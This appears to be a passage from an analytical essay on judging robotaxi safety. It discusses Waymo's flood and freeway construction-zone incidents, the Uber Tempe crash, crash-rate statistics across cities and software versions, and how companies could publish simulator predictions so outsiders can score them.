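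A passenger in the same storm said her car got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). If she was right about the speed, the software may not have detected that water, whereas in April it did.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that flooding stopped Waymo cars again on 18 November. The stopped cars caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in San Francisco. The original fault had not necessarily returned, because a car that correctly stops short of deep water also blocks the street.

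### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that one of the company's engineering directors had said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo therefore knew about this type of hazard before the launch, but the remark does not show whether it had simulated closures like those where its cars later failed.

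In April 2026 six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger from one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

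Waymo changed the software to correct both causes and to slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone. It resumed freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued testing with people behind the wheel. It said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

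California will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. The department stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. This is the clearest public case of a repair that satisfied the company but failed on the road, and it resembles the overfitted repairs described earlier. But Waymo has not published the cause of the November incidents, and its recall report describes what the new software does but not how the company tested it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a simulator wrongly predicted that the repair would work.

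### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators could therefore trace the failure to a gap in the design, which the public documents on Waymo's freeway incidents do not do.

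Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. The company told investigators that this version would have detected the woman 88 metres away and started braking four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay is good evidence that the new software could handle that recording, but much weaker evidence that it could handle other pedestrians, because the engineers had made their changes with this crash in mind.

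The NTSB also considered how testing was designed and approved when it investigated the 2017 crash of an automated shuttle in Las Vegas, which happened on the shuttle's first day with passengers (*Automated Driving Systems Investigations*).

### Rare events, new cities and new software

Waymo's record is strong evidence about the overall rate of injury crashes on city streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven almost as far as the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the human death rate used in that calculation, only about three deaths would be expected over this distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes.

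Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many fatal human errors. The simulation cannot show how often the software would cause a fatal crash, because a sample of human crashes doesn't include mistakes that only the software makes.

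Software failures can also come in clusters, because every car in the fleet runs much the same program. For example, seven cars entered Bay Area construction zones on one day in May. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for most collisions, but if one type of crash always came in groups of five, the true standard error for that type would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the formula gives.

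Results from one city are only a rough guide to the next. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles varies from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage by which Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in a new city may therefore depend more on the local human drivers than on Waymo's cars. In Atlanta, Waymo has had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, so the 95% interval for its rate there is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.7 per million. Waymo also offers rides in Denver, but its comparison with human drivers includes hardly any driving in snow.

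New software is harder to assess because the published figures combine many versions. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 13 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Waymo's fleet, which drives millions of miles a week, could cover that in weeks. Detecting a doubling in serious crashes, of which there have been only three, would take about 800 million miles. The August 2025 release shows that an update can introduce a dangerous fault while the overall injury rate hardly changes.

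### What outsiders would need to see

Companies sometimes publish a simulated result when it supports them. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

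That prediction depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human hits at 14 mph rather than the car's 6 mph by braking about a quarter of a second later. Shortening or lengthening that delay by a tenth of a second would change the human's impact speed to about 12 or 16 mph.

The starting speed matters even more. The braking distance from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, and the distance to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15² = 225. A car that approached at 15 mph and braked at the same point would have stopped just short of the child. A driver who had noticed the school and the other children might well have slowed down that much. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near a school at that time of day, which a model that starts both drivers at 17 mph cannot show.

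Regulators can demand the underlying evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to the school bus violations and to hand over the documents. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo a similar question about simulations. The answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so the regulator may know far more than the public.

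A useful disclosure would include predictions that the company made before the results were known:

- For each major release, the company would predict the rates of fairly common events, such as hard braking or minor contacts, with a margin of error and the version of the simulator.
- Some months later, it would publish the actual counts and the number of relevant encounters, such as stopped school buses or lane closures.
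- For each recall, it would state whether its tests had included the scenario before the failure, and whether the old software failed when engineers recreated the event in the simulator.
- It would also state how many new variations the repaired software had passed, and how many of those tests were physical.

Outsiders could then score the simulator's predictions. If a company published 50 predictions with 90% intervals, about 45 intervals should contain the actual result. If only 35 did, either the simulator or the assumptions about traffic would be less accurate than the company believed. The recall disclosures would help distinguish between the four explanations, which crash statistics cannot do.

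Companies may resist publishing detailed test results, which could help competitors, or predictions of injuries, which could become evidence in a lawsuit. They could reduce these risks by giving their predictions to a regulator that would publish only the accuracy scores. A simulator's accuracy on common events would still be an imperfect guide to its accuracy on rare ones, because one that predicts hard braking well may not model a remote assistant's mistakes at all.
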